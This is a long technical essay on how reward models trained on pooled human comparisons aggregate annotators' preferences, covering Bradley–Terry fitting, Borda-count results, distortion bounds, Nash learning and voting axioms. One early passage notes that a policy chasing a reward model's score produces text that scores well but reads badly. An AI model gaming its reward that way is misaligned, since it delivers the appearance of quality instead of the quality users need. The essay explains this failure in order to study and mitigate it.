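# Reward models trained on pooled human preferences: what one score leaves out

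## How many people's comparisons become one score

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, a prediction of how much people prefer that response. Chatbot developers train it on many thousands of comparisons made by many people, called annotators. In each comparison, an annotator looks at two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. The developers then train the chatbot's language model, called the policy, to write responses that the reward model scores highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

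Developers usually pool everyone's comparisons into one dataset and train the reward model without information about who made each one. Critics object that pooling hides lasting differences between people, changes in what they want, and the several qualities that go into each choice. Defenders answer that most disagreement in such data is noise, which averages out. Who is right depends at least partly on both the arithmetic of pooling and facts about the annotators.

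Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, developed the method on simulated robots and Atari games. They wanted to train for goals that people can recognise on sight but can't easily express as a formula, such as a good backflip. Contractors watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one in about three to five seconds. Between fifteen minutes and five hours of these comparisons was enough for the system to learn most of the standard tasks. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the idea at OpenAI to GPT-3, a language model that continued text well but followed instructions badly. They hired about 40 contractors to write and rank responses, and called the resulting models InstructGPT. The contractors preferred the output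 of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to that of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

### From a choice to a score

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to get red wine out of a carpet. Response A is three plain sentences. Response B is a long numbered list with warnings about bleach. An annotator reads both and picks A. The reward model has a current score for each, r(A) and r(B), and the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952 for ranking things by pairwise contests, turns the scores into a probability:

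P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

The logistic function, σ, maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A score gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Only the gap matters, so adding ten to every score leaves these percentages unchanged. Christiano and colleagues compare this method to chess ratings, where the difference in points between two players gives an estimate of the chance that one beats the other.

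Training then adjusts the network to reduce the log-loss, which is the negative natural log of the probability the model gave to the annotator's choice. If the model gave A a 90% chance and the annotator picked A, the loss is about 0.1. If the model gave A only a 10% chance, the loss is about 2.3, and the correction is much larger.

Suppose the carpet question has a hundred labels, 73 for A and 27 for B. Each label for A pushes the gap up with a force of 1 − σ(gap), and each label for B pushes it down with a force of σ(gap). The pushes cancel when 73 × (1 − σ(gap)) = 27 × σ(gap), which gives σ(gap) = 0.73 and a fitted gap of ln(73/27), or about 1. A wider gap would increase the loss on the 27 labels for B by more than it reduced the loss on the 73 for A.

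Real datasets almost never have a hundred labels on one pair. Ouyang and colleagues had a contractor rank four to nine responses to each prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs, and to save money they had only one contractor label most comparisons. The network therefore has to reach its 73% by generalizing from similar pairs (short plain answers against long cautious ones, say), which means it pools across prompts as well as people. It also gets fewer independent opinions than pairs, because the pairs from one ranking are strongly correlated. This correlation made the reward model overfit in a single pass when the team shuffled the pairs into one dataset as if they were separate.

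With the reward model fixed, the policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. A reward model is only a stand-in for people, though, and a policy that chases its score too hard finds text that scores well and reads badly. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for straying from the starting model. The policy maximises the average of

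r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))

where x is the prompt, y the response, π(y|x) the policy's probability of writing that response, π_ref(y|x) the starting model's probability, and β the weight of the penalty. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a survey of these methods, give the solution: the best policy writes y with a probability proportional to π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β).

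Suppose the starting model was equally likely to write either response. Under that formula, with β at 1, the trained policy picks A over B 73% of the time, which happens to match the annotators. With β at 0.1, it picks A 99.995% of the time. A developer would want this if A really is the better answer, but if the 27 people in a hundred who chose B have a settled taste for it, the chatbot will almost never give them the response they prefer. Raheja and Pochhi note that with no penalty at all, the optimum is to write the single top-scoring response every time.

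The labels don't distinguish between those situations. The 73% could come from a hundred annotators who each pick A about three times in four, or from 73 who always pick A and 27 who always pick B. Both populations produce the same hundred labels, the same loss and the same gap of 1. In either case, two annotators picked at random would agree about 61% of the time. Telling the populations apart requires asking the same annotators again. Those in the first population would repeat their earlier answer about 61% of the time, while those in the second would always repeat it.

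*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced DPO, a popular method that trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. It does this by using the solution above to express the reward in terms of the policy's own probabilities. DPO still assumes that the Bradley–Terry formula generated the choices, so it treats 73 votes against 27 the same way a reward model does.

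### What falls away

Each comparison enters the loss function as a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected response. Anything else that affected the choice is hidden context.

The most obvious loss is the annotator's identity. The InstructGPT contractors were mostly English-speaking people in the United States or Southeast Asia. Most pairs had only one label, so the developers could not see where another contractor would have chosen differently. The label also omits the reason for the choice, which can depend on the instructions. Ouyang and colleagues asked contractors to prioritize helpfulness to the user during training, then truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. The labels alone don't show which instructions the contractors were following.

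Developers often collect data on how strongly people prefer one response to another, but discard it before training the reward model. Nathan Lambert's online textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes an eight-point scale from Anthropic's early work on Claude, running from "A is far better" to "B is far better". Developers then reduced those grades to a winner and a loser for training. A gap of 1 between the fitted scores for A and B reflects how often people chose A, not how much better they found it.

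The formula also omits the date of each comparison. A typical contract for preference data runs for about six weeks, according to Lambert, and developers may train on the data long afterwards.

Some annotators have no view. Christiano and colleagues let people say that two clips were equally good, which they recorded as half a vote for each, or that they couldn't compare the clips, in which case the researchers discarded the pair. A hundred annotators with firm views, split fifty to fifty, would also average half a vote for each clip. An eight-point scale has no midpoint, so annotators with no preference still have to record one.

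### Where human preferences still do the work

In early 2023, developers working on post-training, the work on a language model after its initial training on text, gave much of their attention to RLHF. RLHF is now one part of post-training, which The RLHF Book says also includes training on example answers and a newer method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks a maths answer or runs a piece of code. Whether the code runs does not depend on anyone's taste. But *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) points out that even on these tasks developers may want to reward style, consistency or length, which an answer key does not cover.

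For open-ended tasks, the main alternative to a reward model trained on preferences is the rubric, a written list of criteria that a language model checks one at a time and combines into a reward. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) criticises the single RLHF score as opaque and easy to over-optimise, and these faults are much of the reason rubrics appeal. *JudgmentBench* (2026) calls rubrics and preference comparisons the two dominant forms of supervision where no checkable reward exists, and cites work in which rubrics did better at instruction-following. Human comparisons can also be used to train the model that writes the rubrics. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), that model is rewarded when its rubric ranks the report that annotators preferred above the one they rejected.

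Developers also use language models to compare responses. In *Lecture 7* of his course on the subject, Lambert explains that synthetic data is cheaper and faster to collect than human data, but became reliable enough for post-training only with GPT-4-class models. The argument over pooling bears most directly on the parts of a chatbot's behaviour that no program can check, such as tone, tact and how much to say. How the newest chatbots divide the work between human and AI labels is not public, so it is hard to know from outside how much the argument matters for any given product.

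### The criticisms and the noise defence

The most familiar criticism is that people's preferences differ. The Bradley–Terry formula assumes a single underlying set of scores, and Raheja and Pochhi list differences between annotators among the ways real data violate that assumption. Ouyang and colleagues had already written of their own system that the average preference may be the wrong target when annotators disagree, and that for text that mostly affects a minority group, it may be better to give that group's members more weight.

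Critics also argue that judgements change. Lambert argues in *Lecture 8* that preferences drift during and after labelling and depend on how the question is framed. If so, a label collected once and trained on repeatedly may not match what the labeller would prefer later or under a different framing.

One label also covers several aspects, or qualities that a person could judge separately, such as correctness, brevity or harmlessness. This would be a problem even with a single annotator who never changed her mind. She might prefer response A to B because A is more accurate, B to C because B is shorter, and C to A because C is kinder. No scores can reproduce that cycle, because A's score would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's.

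The defence rests on a different interpretation of the same formula. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for learning from preferences, observes that fitting the Bradley–Terry model amounts to assuming a stochastic teacher, someone with one consistent set of values whose answers vary, most of all when two options are close. Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10% chance that the annotator answers at random, because people make mistakes even when the difference is obvious. On this interpretation, 73% for A means that A is somewhat better and that the difference is easy to miss. The remedy is then to collect more labels, which reduces the sampling error on a 73% share from about 4.4 percentage points with a hundred independent labels to 0.44 with ten thousand. Knowing who gave which answer would add very little.

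Ouyang and colleagues report some evidence that supports the defenders. They divided their annotators into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time, and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the choices of these new annotators 69.6% of the time, against 72.4% for annotators whose labels were in the training data. Pairs of training annotators agreed with each other 72.6% of the time (this measures agreement between people, unlike the 73% share in the carpet example), so the models predicted new people's choices nearly as well as a fellow annotator would have. A separate set of contractors, hired without the screening test, liked InstructGPT about as much as the original annotators did.

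This is decent evidence that the reward model had not just memorised the quirks of a few individuals. It is much weaker evidence that the contractors were not split into camps with different preferences. If two camps each had members in all five groups, a pooled model would learn the majority view and pass the test just as easily. The researchers had also selected the original contractors partly for agreeing with them and had given them shared instructions, which probably made the contractors more alike than members of the public are.

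Defenders also have a practical point, since a single chatbot has to give some answer. Ouyang and colleagues say outright that no system can satisfy everyone's preferences at once, and they claim only to have aligned a model to one particular group of people. But averaging removes only errors that are independent and scattered around a shared judgement. If 27 in every 100 labellers consistently dissent, their dissent will still make up 27% of the labels after a million comparisons. The noise defence therefore depends on how much of the disagreement is persistent, meaning it would remain if the same people answered again.

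No single kind of study can settle that. Mathematical analysis can establish what a pooled score converges to for a given population, which under some conditions is the ranking from a voting rule called the Borda count. It can also establish what anonymous labels could never reveal, but it has to assume what the population is like. Counts of disagreement in labelled datasets show how much people disagree and suggest possible causes. If each person judged each pair only once, these counts cannot distinguish conviction from carelessness, and researchers have to ask the same people about the same pairs again. Labelling each quality separately can show whether different qualities favour different responses in practice.

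Training experiments often use simulated annotators, which are programs or language models that choose by a rule the experimenter picked. These experiments can show that a method recovers differences between annotators when they exist, but not whether real people differ in that way. Tests on real people's labels address that question more directly, but a null result is ambiguous. If a model given each annotator's identity predicts choices no better than a pooled model, the annotators may have similar preferences, or each may have given too few labels to learn from. Observing deployed chatbots shows what users actually get, but the reward model is only one of several things that shaped their responses.

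## Mathematical analysis: what the pooled score ends up measuring

The carpet question had only two responses, so a single score gap could reproduce the annotators' votes exactly. With three responses, an exact match is usually impossible because there are three pairwise vote shares but only two independent score gaps. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) derives the compromise that training produces instead.

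If a developer has unlimited comparisons, draws the pairs uniformly at random, and uses a reward model that can give any response any score, the fitted scores rank the responses by Borda count, a voting rule that orders options by their average rate of winning against the other options. The count runs from 0, for a response that nobody prefers to any other, to 1, for a response that everyone prefers to every other.

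The proof extends the balance of pushes from the carpet example. For each response a, training stops moving the score when

Σ σ(r(a) − r(c)) = Σ p(a, c)

where both sums run over the other responses c, and p(a, c) is the share of people who prefer a to c. The left side is the total of wins that the model predicts for a, and the right side is the total that a actually gets. Individual predictions can be badly off as long as the totals agree.

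If r(a) > r(b), the model predicts that response a does better than response b against any third response, and that a beats b more often than not, so a has the higher predicted total. Predicted totals equal actual totals, so a also has the higher actual total and therefore the higher Borda count.

This calculation depends only on the shares p(a, c), so the theorem covers every kind of hidden context, including annotators who follow different instructions or change their minds over time.

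### Two ways to lose

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the problem with the example of a company that trains an assistant for high-school students applying to college. The company asks its users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Most users come from high-income families and would rather see something else.

Suppose 80% of users value leaving out the grant information at 0.1 and including it at 0, while the other 20%, the poorer students, value including it at 1 and leaving it out at 0. Including it has the higher average utility, at 0.2 × 1 = 0.20 compared with 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 for omitting it. But each label counts the same, even though the poorer students care ten times as much. If everyone picks the response they prefer, 80% of the labels favour omission, and the fitted score gap between including and omitting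 the information is ln(0.2/0.8), or about −1.39.

The response that most people prefer can also lose. Suppose 60% of annotators rank three responses A, B, C, from best to worst, and 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats B and C by 60 to 40 each, and everyone prefers B to C. Summing the win percentages gives A 120, B 140 and C 40. The fitted scores are about 0 for A, 0.31 for B and −1.24 for C, so the reward model puts B first although 60% of people prefer A. It predicts that A beats B only 42% of the time and beats C 78% of the time. Both figures should be 60%, but they add up to the same total of 120, which is what the fit has to match. More data will not fix this, since the model already fits the shares as well as it can.

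Removing C from the comparisons reverses the order, and A now leads B by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Nobody's opinion of A or B has changed. C was never likely to rank first, but it had raised B's score relative to A's because B won every comparison with it.

In the college example, the majority preferred the response with the lower average utility. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that pooling can also go wrong when majority preference and average utility agree. In their example, one response has a utility of 10 for 60% of people and 0 for the rest, a second has a utility of 3 for 90% and 1 for the rest, and a third has a utility of 2 for everyone. The first has the highest average utility, at 6 against 2.8 and 2, and a majority prefers it to each of the others. But the second gets the top score because it wins 65% of its comparisons, mostly by beating the third, while the first wins 60%.

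The result also depends on how often each response appears in the comparisons. If the developer draws responses unevenly, a win against a common response counts more than a win against a rare one. In the A, B, C example, B comes first only if C makes up more than a fifth of the responses drawn.

Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, checked how often this matters with real people's opinions. They took 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys, estimated how much each answer option appealed to different groups of respondents, and computed Borda rankings. Changing how the options were sampled reordered the ranking for 306 questions, about 20%, and changed the top option for 136. For half of those 306, shifting less than 23% of the sampling weight was enough to reorder the ranking. The effect is too common to dismiss, although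 these were survey answers rather than chatbot responses, and the researchers were looking for a change that would alter the ranking.

### An incentive to misreport

When Borda count is used as a voting rule, people can sometimes get a better result by lying. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that pooled reward models share this long-known weakness. In the A, B, C example, the people who want A could say they prefer C to B. Each such lie takes a win from B and gives it to C, which is too far behind to threaten A. If slightly more than a third of A's supporters do this, B's total falls below 120 and A gets the top score.

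The theorem implies that this could happen, but the paper does not report any annotators doing it. To lie strategically, an annotator would need some idea of how other people were voting and a reason to care about the outcome. Paid contractors probably have neither, but users whose feedback a company trains on might have both, particularly if they are organised.

### When the pooled ranking is right

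The same paper contains the best mathematical argument for pooling. Each person's utility for a response differs by some amount from the average utility of that response over everyone. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if these differences are independent across responses and follow the same distribution for every response, the fitted scores rank responses by average utility. The distribution must also satisfy a mild condition, as the normal and uniform distributions do.

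This is a more precise version of the noise defence, and it also covers lasting disagreement, because the theorem counts both momentary slips and settled tastes as leftovers. People could disagree persistently about everything and the pooled ranking would still be right, provided that they disagreed in the same way about each response. The college example doesn't meet this condition, because opinions about including the grant information range from 0 to 1, while opinions about omitting it range only from 0 to 0.1. So persistent disagreement doesn't by itself show that pooling has got the order wrong, and it matters whether some responses divide people more than others do.

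The theorem concerns the order of the scores and does not guarantee the right gaps between them, which also affect the trained policy.

Another result in the paper explains what goes wrong when the condition fails. A response's Borda count equals its percentile among all the responses on each person's own scale, averaged over people. Someone who finds one answer life-changing and the rest useless gives that answer the same top percentile as someone who barely prefers it. Pooling therefore tends to underweight very strong likes and dislikes.

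That isn't always a fault. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous, and percentiles at least stop one group from dominating by feeling more strongly. A defender of pooling could reasonably prefer percentiles for that reason, but would then be arguing that each person's ranking should count equally, not that the score measures how much good a response does.

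In general, even a better algorithm could not recover average utility from the same comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this with two populations. In both, response a is worth 0 to everyone. In the first population, b is worth 3 to half the people and −1 to the other half, so its average is 1. In the second, b is worth 1 to half and −3 to the other half, so its average is −1. People always pick what they prefer, so both populations split evenly between a and b. An algorithm receives the same data from each and has to return the same ranking, which will be wrong for one of them. Shirali and colleagues prove a similar impossibility for people whose choices are noisy, including those who follow the Bradley–Terry formula.

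One remedy is to have each person rate each response on a shared numerical scale, since ordinary least-squares fitting would then recover the average. This works only if one person's 7 means the same as another's, and doubt about that is a large part of why developers ask for comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose instead to keep the comparisons and train a reward model that outputs a spread of scores, as a warning that hidden context is affecting the comparisons.

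### How much average utility pooling can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how bad the damage can be, which an impossibility proof doesn't show. They use a quantity from voting theory called distortion. They divide the highest average utility that any permitted policy could achieve by the average utility of the policy that the training method produces, then take the largest value of this ratio over all possible populations. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2.5 means that in the worst case users get only 40% of the achievable average utility.

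In this model, each person values every response between 0 and 1 and picks x over y with probability σ(β(u(x) − u(y))). β measures how reliably people's choices follow their values and is unrelated to the penalty weight β in the training objective. At β = 5, someone who values one response at 1 and another at 0 picks the first 99.3% of the time.

When each person supplies a single comparison, Gölz and colleagues prove that no method, however clever, can guarantee a distortion below

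(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

which is about 2.5 at β = 5. If people supply several comparisons each, the same bound applies to any method that rarely picks a response which loses to every other response.

The college example shows where the formula comes from. Suppose the students keep the same utilities as before but now choose with some noise, following the Bradley–Terry formula.

| β | Chance of picking a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Share of labels for including the grant information | Distortion no method can avoid | Upper limit for RLHF without a drift penalty |
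|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 52.6% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 50.1% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 41.5% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

At β = 1 the grant information gets the higher pooled score, even though 80% of students would rather not see it. Their preference is so slight that they choose almost at random, while the poorer students choose more consistently. This difference in consistency gives information about how strongly each group cares. At β = 10 most of that information is lost. Some randomness in each person's choices therefore helps a pooled model find the response with the highest average utility.

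The loss occurs because the logistic curve flattens as preferences get stronger. At β = 5, a very slight preference shifts a person's votes at a rate of 125 percentage points per unit of utility. A preference worth a whole unit shifts them only 49 points, from 50% to 99.3%, because nobody can vote for something more than 100% of the time. Per unit of utility, the slight preference therefore shifts votes 2.5 times as much.

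Gölz and colleagues prove the bound with a small minority who value one response at 1 and all others at 0, and a large majority who slightly prefer every other response to that one. They size the groups so that the labels split evenly on every pair of responses. No algorithm can then identify the minority's favourite, although its average utility is about 2.5 times that of any other response. The college example is very close to this worst case, because including the information has exactly 2.5 times the average utility of omitting it, and at β = 5 the labels split almost evenly.

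### Why RLHF does worse

If the policy is free to move away from the starting model, RLHF trains it to put all its probability on the response with the highest Borda count. Its distortion is then at most the square of the unavoidable level. Gölz and colleagues show that for large β it is also at least about β, which is twice the unavoidable level. The same bounds apply to Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks language models by fitting the same formula to users' votes.

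RLHF's distortion gets much worse once the policy has to stay near the starting model, as it does in practice, and can grow exponentially with β. DPO is equivalent to RLHF in this analysis, so it has the same problem.

The proof uses three responses, a, b and c, with β set to 5. In it, 97.5% of people value c at 1, a at 0.2 and b at 0, while the remaining 2.5% value b at 1 and the others at 0. Almost everyone prefers c, so a and b rarely beat it. But b wins 3.14% of its comparisons with c, because the 2.5% strongly prefer b, while a wins only 3.00%. If nearly all the comparisons involving a or b are against c, the reward model scores b above a.

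This would do no harm if the policy could write c. But suppose the starting model almost never writes c, and the limit on straying from that model keeps the policy from writing it much more often. The policy then has to choose between a and b, and it picks b, which has an average utility of 0.025, over a, which has 0.195. People lose almost nine-tenths of the value they could have had because the developer fitted the scores mostly on comparisons with c.

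This case is contrived. With this population, c would have to make up more than about 99.4% of the responses drawn for comparison. Real developers often compare responses from a model much closer to the one they are training. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when the compared responses come from the starting model, but they show that the distortion can be arbitrarily large if the two responses in a pair are correlated instead of drawn independently.

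### Nash learning from human feedback

Nash learning from human feedback, one of the alternatives that Gölz and colleagues examine, reaches the unavoidable bound exactly. It estimates how often each response beats each other response, rather than giving each one a single score, and looks for a policy that no rival policy would beat more than half the time. This policy is a Nash equilibrium of a contest between two policies that must both stay within the same distance of the starting model. The solution is sometimes a mixture of responses, which is useful when preferences run in a cycle.

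In the A, B, C example, Nash learning always picks A, whether or not C is included, because A beats each of the others by 60 to 40.

The proof of the Nash policy's guarantee is short. The policy wins at least half of its contests against every permitted rival, including the policy with the highest average utility. The bend in the logistic curve therefore limits how far its utility can fall below that rival's to the factor given above. RLHF's reward model instead scores each response by how well it does against the pool, so the proof has to convert win rates into utilities twice, once for the winning response and once for the best one, which is why the RLHF limit contains a square.

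Nash learning can be optimal in this sense and still disadvantage minorities. In the college example, when students always pick what they prefer, it omits the grant information, as RLHF does, because 80% of the votes favor omitting it. Optimality guarantees only that it does no worse than the comparisons make unavoidable.

All of these are worst-case figures for a population designed to defeat the method, not estimates of what real users lose. Gölz and colleagues suggest a β of about 4.6, assuming that 1% of the time a person would pick the worst possible response over the best. This gives Nash learning a distortion of about 2.34, which they call quite reasonable for a worst case. If real disagreements look more like identically distributed noise, RLHF may lose very little. Their model also treats each prompt separately and leaves out errors in generalizing between prompts.

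### Why average reward, and what it takes to learn it

So far average utility has been the standard, with little justification. Shirali and colleagues offer a justification for it. They divide users into types, each with its own reward function, and ask how to combine those functions when one policy has to serve everyone.

Since only the gaps between a person's scores affect their choices, a sensible way of combining people's scores should give the same ranking after a constant is added to all of one person's scores. Suppose response A is worth 2 to Ann and 1 to Ben, and response B is worth 0 to Ann and 4 to Ben. A rule that maximises the lowest score picks A, whose lowest score is 1, over B, whose lowest is 0. If ten is added to both of Ann's scores, her choices stay the same, but the lowest scores become 1 for A and 4 for B, so the rule picks B. The average score is higher for B both before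 and after the change.

Shirali and colleagues prove that, under weak technical assumptions, only weighted sums of people's rewards pass this test. That rules out maximising the worst-off group's reward, as MaxMin-RLHF aims to do. Equal weights are then the natural choice, but the researchers acknowledge that how to combine people's rewards is a social and policy question, and that a policymaker might want to give disadvantaged people more weight.

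The argument shows what comparisons can support, which isn't quite the same as what is fair. A developer who could put people's welfare on a common scale some other way could still sensibly care most about the worst off. There is also a problem with the average, because the Bradley–Terry formula estimates how strongly people feel from how consistently they choose. An annotator with strong preferences who chooses carelessly may therefore look like one with weak preferences who chooses carefully.

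Shirali and colleagues give an example of pooling missing this target. One type of user loves long summaries (4 for long, 1 for medium, 0 for short), a second has the same scores with long and short swapped, and a third mildly prefers medium (1, against 0 for the others). Long and short summaries each average 1.33, and medium ones average 1. Yet medium has the highest Borda count, so the pooled reward model ranks it first, even though no type strongly prefers it. The margin is tiny, however, because a medium summary is preferred to a long or short one only about 50.3% of the time. With an ordinary drift penalty, a policy trained on scores that close would barely favour medium summaries.

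Learning the average reward requires some information about who gave which label. The least demanding option Shirali and colleagues consider is to record which pairs of labels came from the same person. The developer can then estimate how much score gaps vary between people, which isn't possible from anonymous labels, and make an approximate correction to DPO.

If a developer has a label from every type of user on every pair, it can learn the right target, the average score gap, exactly from the pairs on which all types agree. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the odds that one person picks A over B are e raised to the gap between that person's scores for A and B. If three types choose independently, the odds that all three pick A, as opposed to all three picking B, are the product of their individual odds, or e raised to the sum of their gaps. Dividing the log of those odds by three gives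 the average gap.

However, the developer has to throw away the rest of the data. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, a loss function that trains the policy directly can reliably find the best policy only if it ignores every pair with a disagreement. As a more practical alternative, they suggest training a separate reward model for each type and averaging the outputs. This uses all the data, but it takes more computation and storage and assumes that the developer can tell the types apart.

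They also tested the consensus method by relabelling a chatbot dataset with three types of simulated annotator, one preferring long texts, one short and one medium-length. An ordinary pooled reward model agreed with the true average reward on 89.6% of test pairs, and one trained on consensus labels agreed on 93.9%. That improvement of 4.3 percentage points is modest, even though they had built strong conflicts into the population.

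### Two voting axioms

*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) instead tests pooled scores against two basic rules of fair voting. Pareto optimality requires that if everyone prefers one response to another, the preferred response gets the higher score. Pairwise majority consistency requires that if a single ranking agrees with the majority on every pair of responses, and the reward model can express that ranking, the fitted scores produce it.

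The A, B, C example violates the second rule. Majorities prefer A to B, A to C and B to C, so the ranking should be A, B, C, but the reward model puts B first. The reward model does satisfy Pareto optimality as long as it can give any score to any response, because a response that everyone prefers to another also has the higher Borda count.

Ge and colleagues show that even Pareto optimality can fail when the reward is linear, meaning a weighted sum of a fixed set of features. Suppose the features are detail and warmth. Response a has 2 units of detail and 1 of warmth, b has 1 of each, and c has 0 of each. Most annotators value detail and warmth equally, so they rank a, b, c. The rest want less detail and don't care about warmth, so they rank c, b, a.

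The two camps disagree about every pair by the same margin, and the loss is lowest when the three scores are evenly spaced. The only way to achieve this is to give detail a positive weight and warmth a weight of zero. Now consider a response with very slightly less detail than c and a bit more warmth. The majority like it better than c because the warmth outweighs the lost detail, and the minority like it better because it has less detail. The reward model gives it a lower score than c. (In the full proof every response gets a near-copy like this, which keeps the data balanced, and annotators compare the copies as well. Their unanimous votes on such a small difference have almost no effect on the fit.)

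Ge and colleagues prove that this failure occurs for a broad family of convex loss functions, including the Bradley–Terry one. In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) show that it can still happen when the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree or a small neural network with one hidden layer of fixed width. They explain that disagreement between annotators penalises large score gaps, so training allocates the limited gaps to the comparisons that affect the loss most and may neglect the others.

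It is less clear how much this matters for a full-sized reward model. Linear rewards describe the last layer of such a network with the lower layers frozen, but developers usually train those layers too. Hollender and Kraiczy also point out that large groups of annotators are rarely unanimous. They think the axiom fits better when the voters are a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. A violation would then give the higher score to a response that is worse on every principle, which would be hard to defend.

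Some methods avoid these failures. Ge and colleagues construct a voting rule for linear rewards that satisfies both axioms, and *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) gives a linear programming method that satisfies both axioms and two further majority conditions. Both approaches replace the usual loss function. Hollender and Kraiczy keep it and change the data instead. They prove that, under suitable assumptions, linear rewards regain Pareto optimality if the comparisons cover every direction in feature space evenly and the two responses in each pair are always the same distance apart. Even with such idealised data, the fitted scores can contradict a consistent majority.

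## Mathematical analysis: what anonymous comparisons cannot reveal

A different loss function or voting rule can repair some of these failures, but no method can recover information that the labels never contained. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) show in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that the information in pooled comparisons is the probability, for each prompt and pair of responses, that a label favours one response over the other. If two populations produce the same probabilities, a method that uses only pooled labels cannot distinguish them.

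The carpet question was one such case, since its votes could have come from wavering annotators or from two firm camps. *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, a workshop paper by Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), describes the full range of populations that could have produced a given vote.

### Three numbers behind one vote

In their model, an annotator who sees two responses, A and B, privately prefers A (+1), prefers B (−1), or has no strict preference (0). Zero covers ties, refusals and responses she can't compare. If the interface forces her to choose anyway, she picks A or B with equal probability. Each annotator has a stable type that sets the chances of the three reactions. Let m be an annotator's average reaction, so that someone who always prefers A has m = 1, and someone who prefers A 80% of the time and B 20% has m = 0.6.

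Three quantities then describe the population's view of this pair:

- μ, the aggregate lean, is the average of m over people.
- τ, the persistent disagreement, is the variance of m between people.
- α is the average chance of having no strict preference.

The share of labels for A is (1 + μ)/2, so anonymous forced choices determine μ exactly. They leave τ and α free to take any values from zero upwards that satisfy

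α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ²

The limits exist because a person who often has no preference can't also lean strongly. Someone with no preference half the time has an m between −0.5 and 0.5. Saravanan and colleagues construct a population for every point in the region, which proves that no other restriction applies.

For the carpet question, μ is 0.46, but τ could be anything from 0 to about 0.79, and α anything from 0 to 0.54. At the upper limit for α, 46 people in a hundred firmly prefer A and the other 54 have no view. Those 54 choose by coin toss and split evenly, which gives 73 labels for A and 27 for B, although nobody prefers B.

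The ambiguity is greatest when the vote splits evenly and μ is 0:

| Population | τ | α | Labels for A | Two people disagree | One person disagrees with herself | "No preference", if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone wavers between A and B | 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Two firm camps of equal size | 1 | 0 | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Nobody has a view | 0 | 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 100% |

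Collecting more anonymous labels doesn't help distinguish waverers from firm camps. Both populations produce the same distribution of labels, so any test's chances of wrongly reporting camps and of wrongly reporting waverers add up to 100%. At least one of these error rates is therefore 50% or more, however many labels are collected.

### Asking again and accepting "no preference"

Asking the same person twice reveals τ. If labels count as +1 and −1, two answers from one person have an average product of m², while answers from two different people have an average product of μ². The chance that two answers differ is half of one minus their average product. Subtracting gives

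disagreement between people − disagreement within a person = τ/2

If two people disagree 50% of the time and one person disagrees with herself 10% of the time, τ is 2 × (0.5 − 0.1) = 0.8. If both figures are 50%, τ is 0, and all the disagreement is momentary.

A τ of 0.8 does not determine α. It could come from two equal camps whose members give their camp's answer about 95% of the time, or from a population in which 40% always pick A, 40% always pick B and 20% have no view and toss a coin. In both cases, people contradict themselves 10% of the time. A "no preference" button would distinguish the two populations, because nobody in the first would press it and 20% of the second would. The button measures α directly, but it can't distinguish waverers from firm camps, since neither would press it. A developer who wants all three quantities needs both remedies.

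The right response to a split vote depends on its cause. Saravanan and colleagues propose asking for more information or abstaining if α is high, personalising if α is low and τ is high, and averaging the noise away if both are low. When users fall into two firm camps, any single answer disappoints the same half every time. If nobody has a view, a personalised model has nothing to learn, and the developer would do better to check whether the prompt was clear.

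A high τ does not by itself justify personalising, though. An annotator who has misread the instructions will misread them the same way next time, and this counts as persistent disagreement, as would a real difference in taste. Saravanan and colleagues acknowledge that τ measures stable variation but does not show whether anyone should respect it.

Estimating these quantities for one pair of responses also takes a lot of labels. If the true τ and α each lie 0.13 from the thresholds in the rule, the paper's guarantee requires about 36,000 anonymous labels, 9,000 repeated pairs of answers and 570 answers with the button for 95% confidence of choosing the right action. Such guarantees are usually very loose, and in the paper's simulations the rule worked reliably with 512 anonymous labels and at most 64 of each of the other two kinds. Even that is far more than most developers collect on any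 one pair. It is cheaper to spread the repeats over many pairs and compare the average disagreement between people with the average disagreement between one person's repeated answers. This gives the average τ for the dataset but doesn't show which comparisons are divisive.

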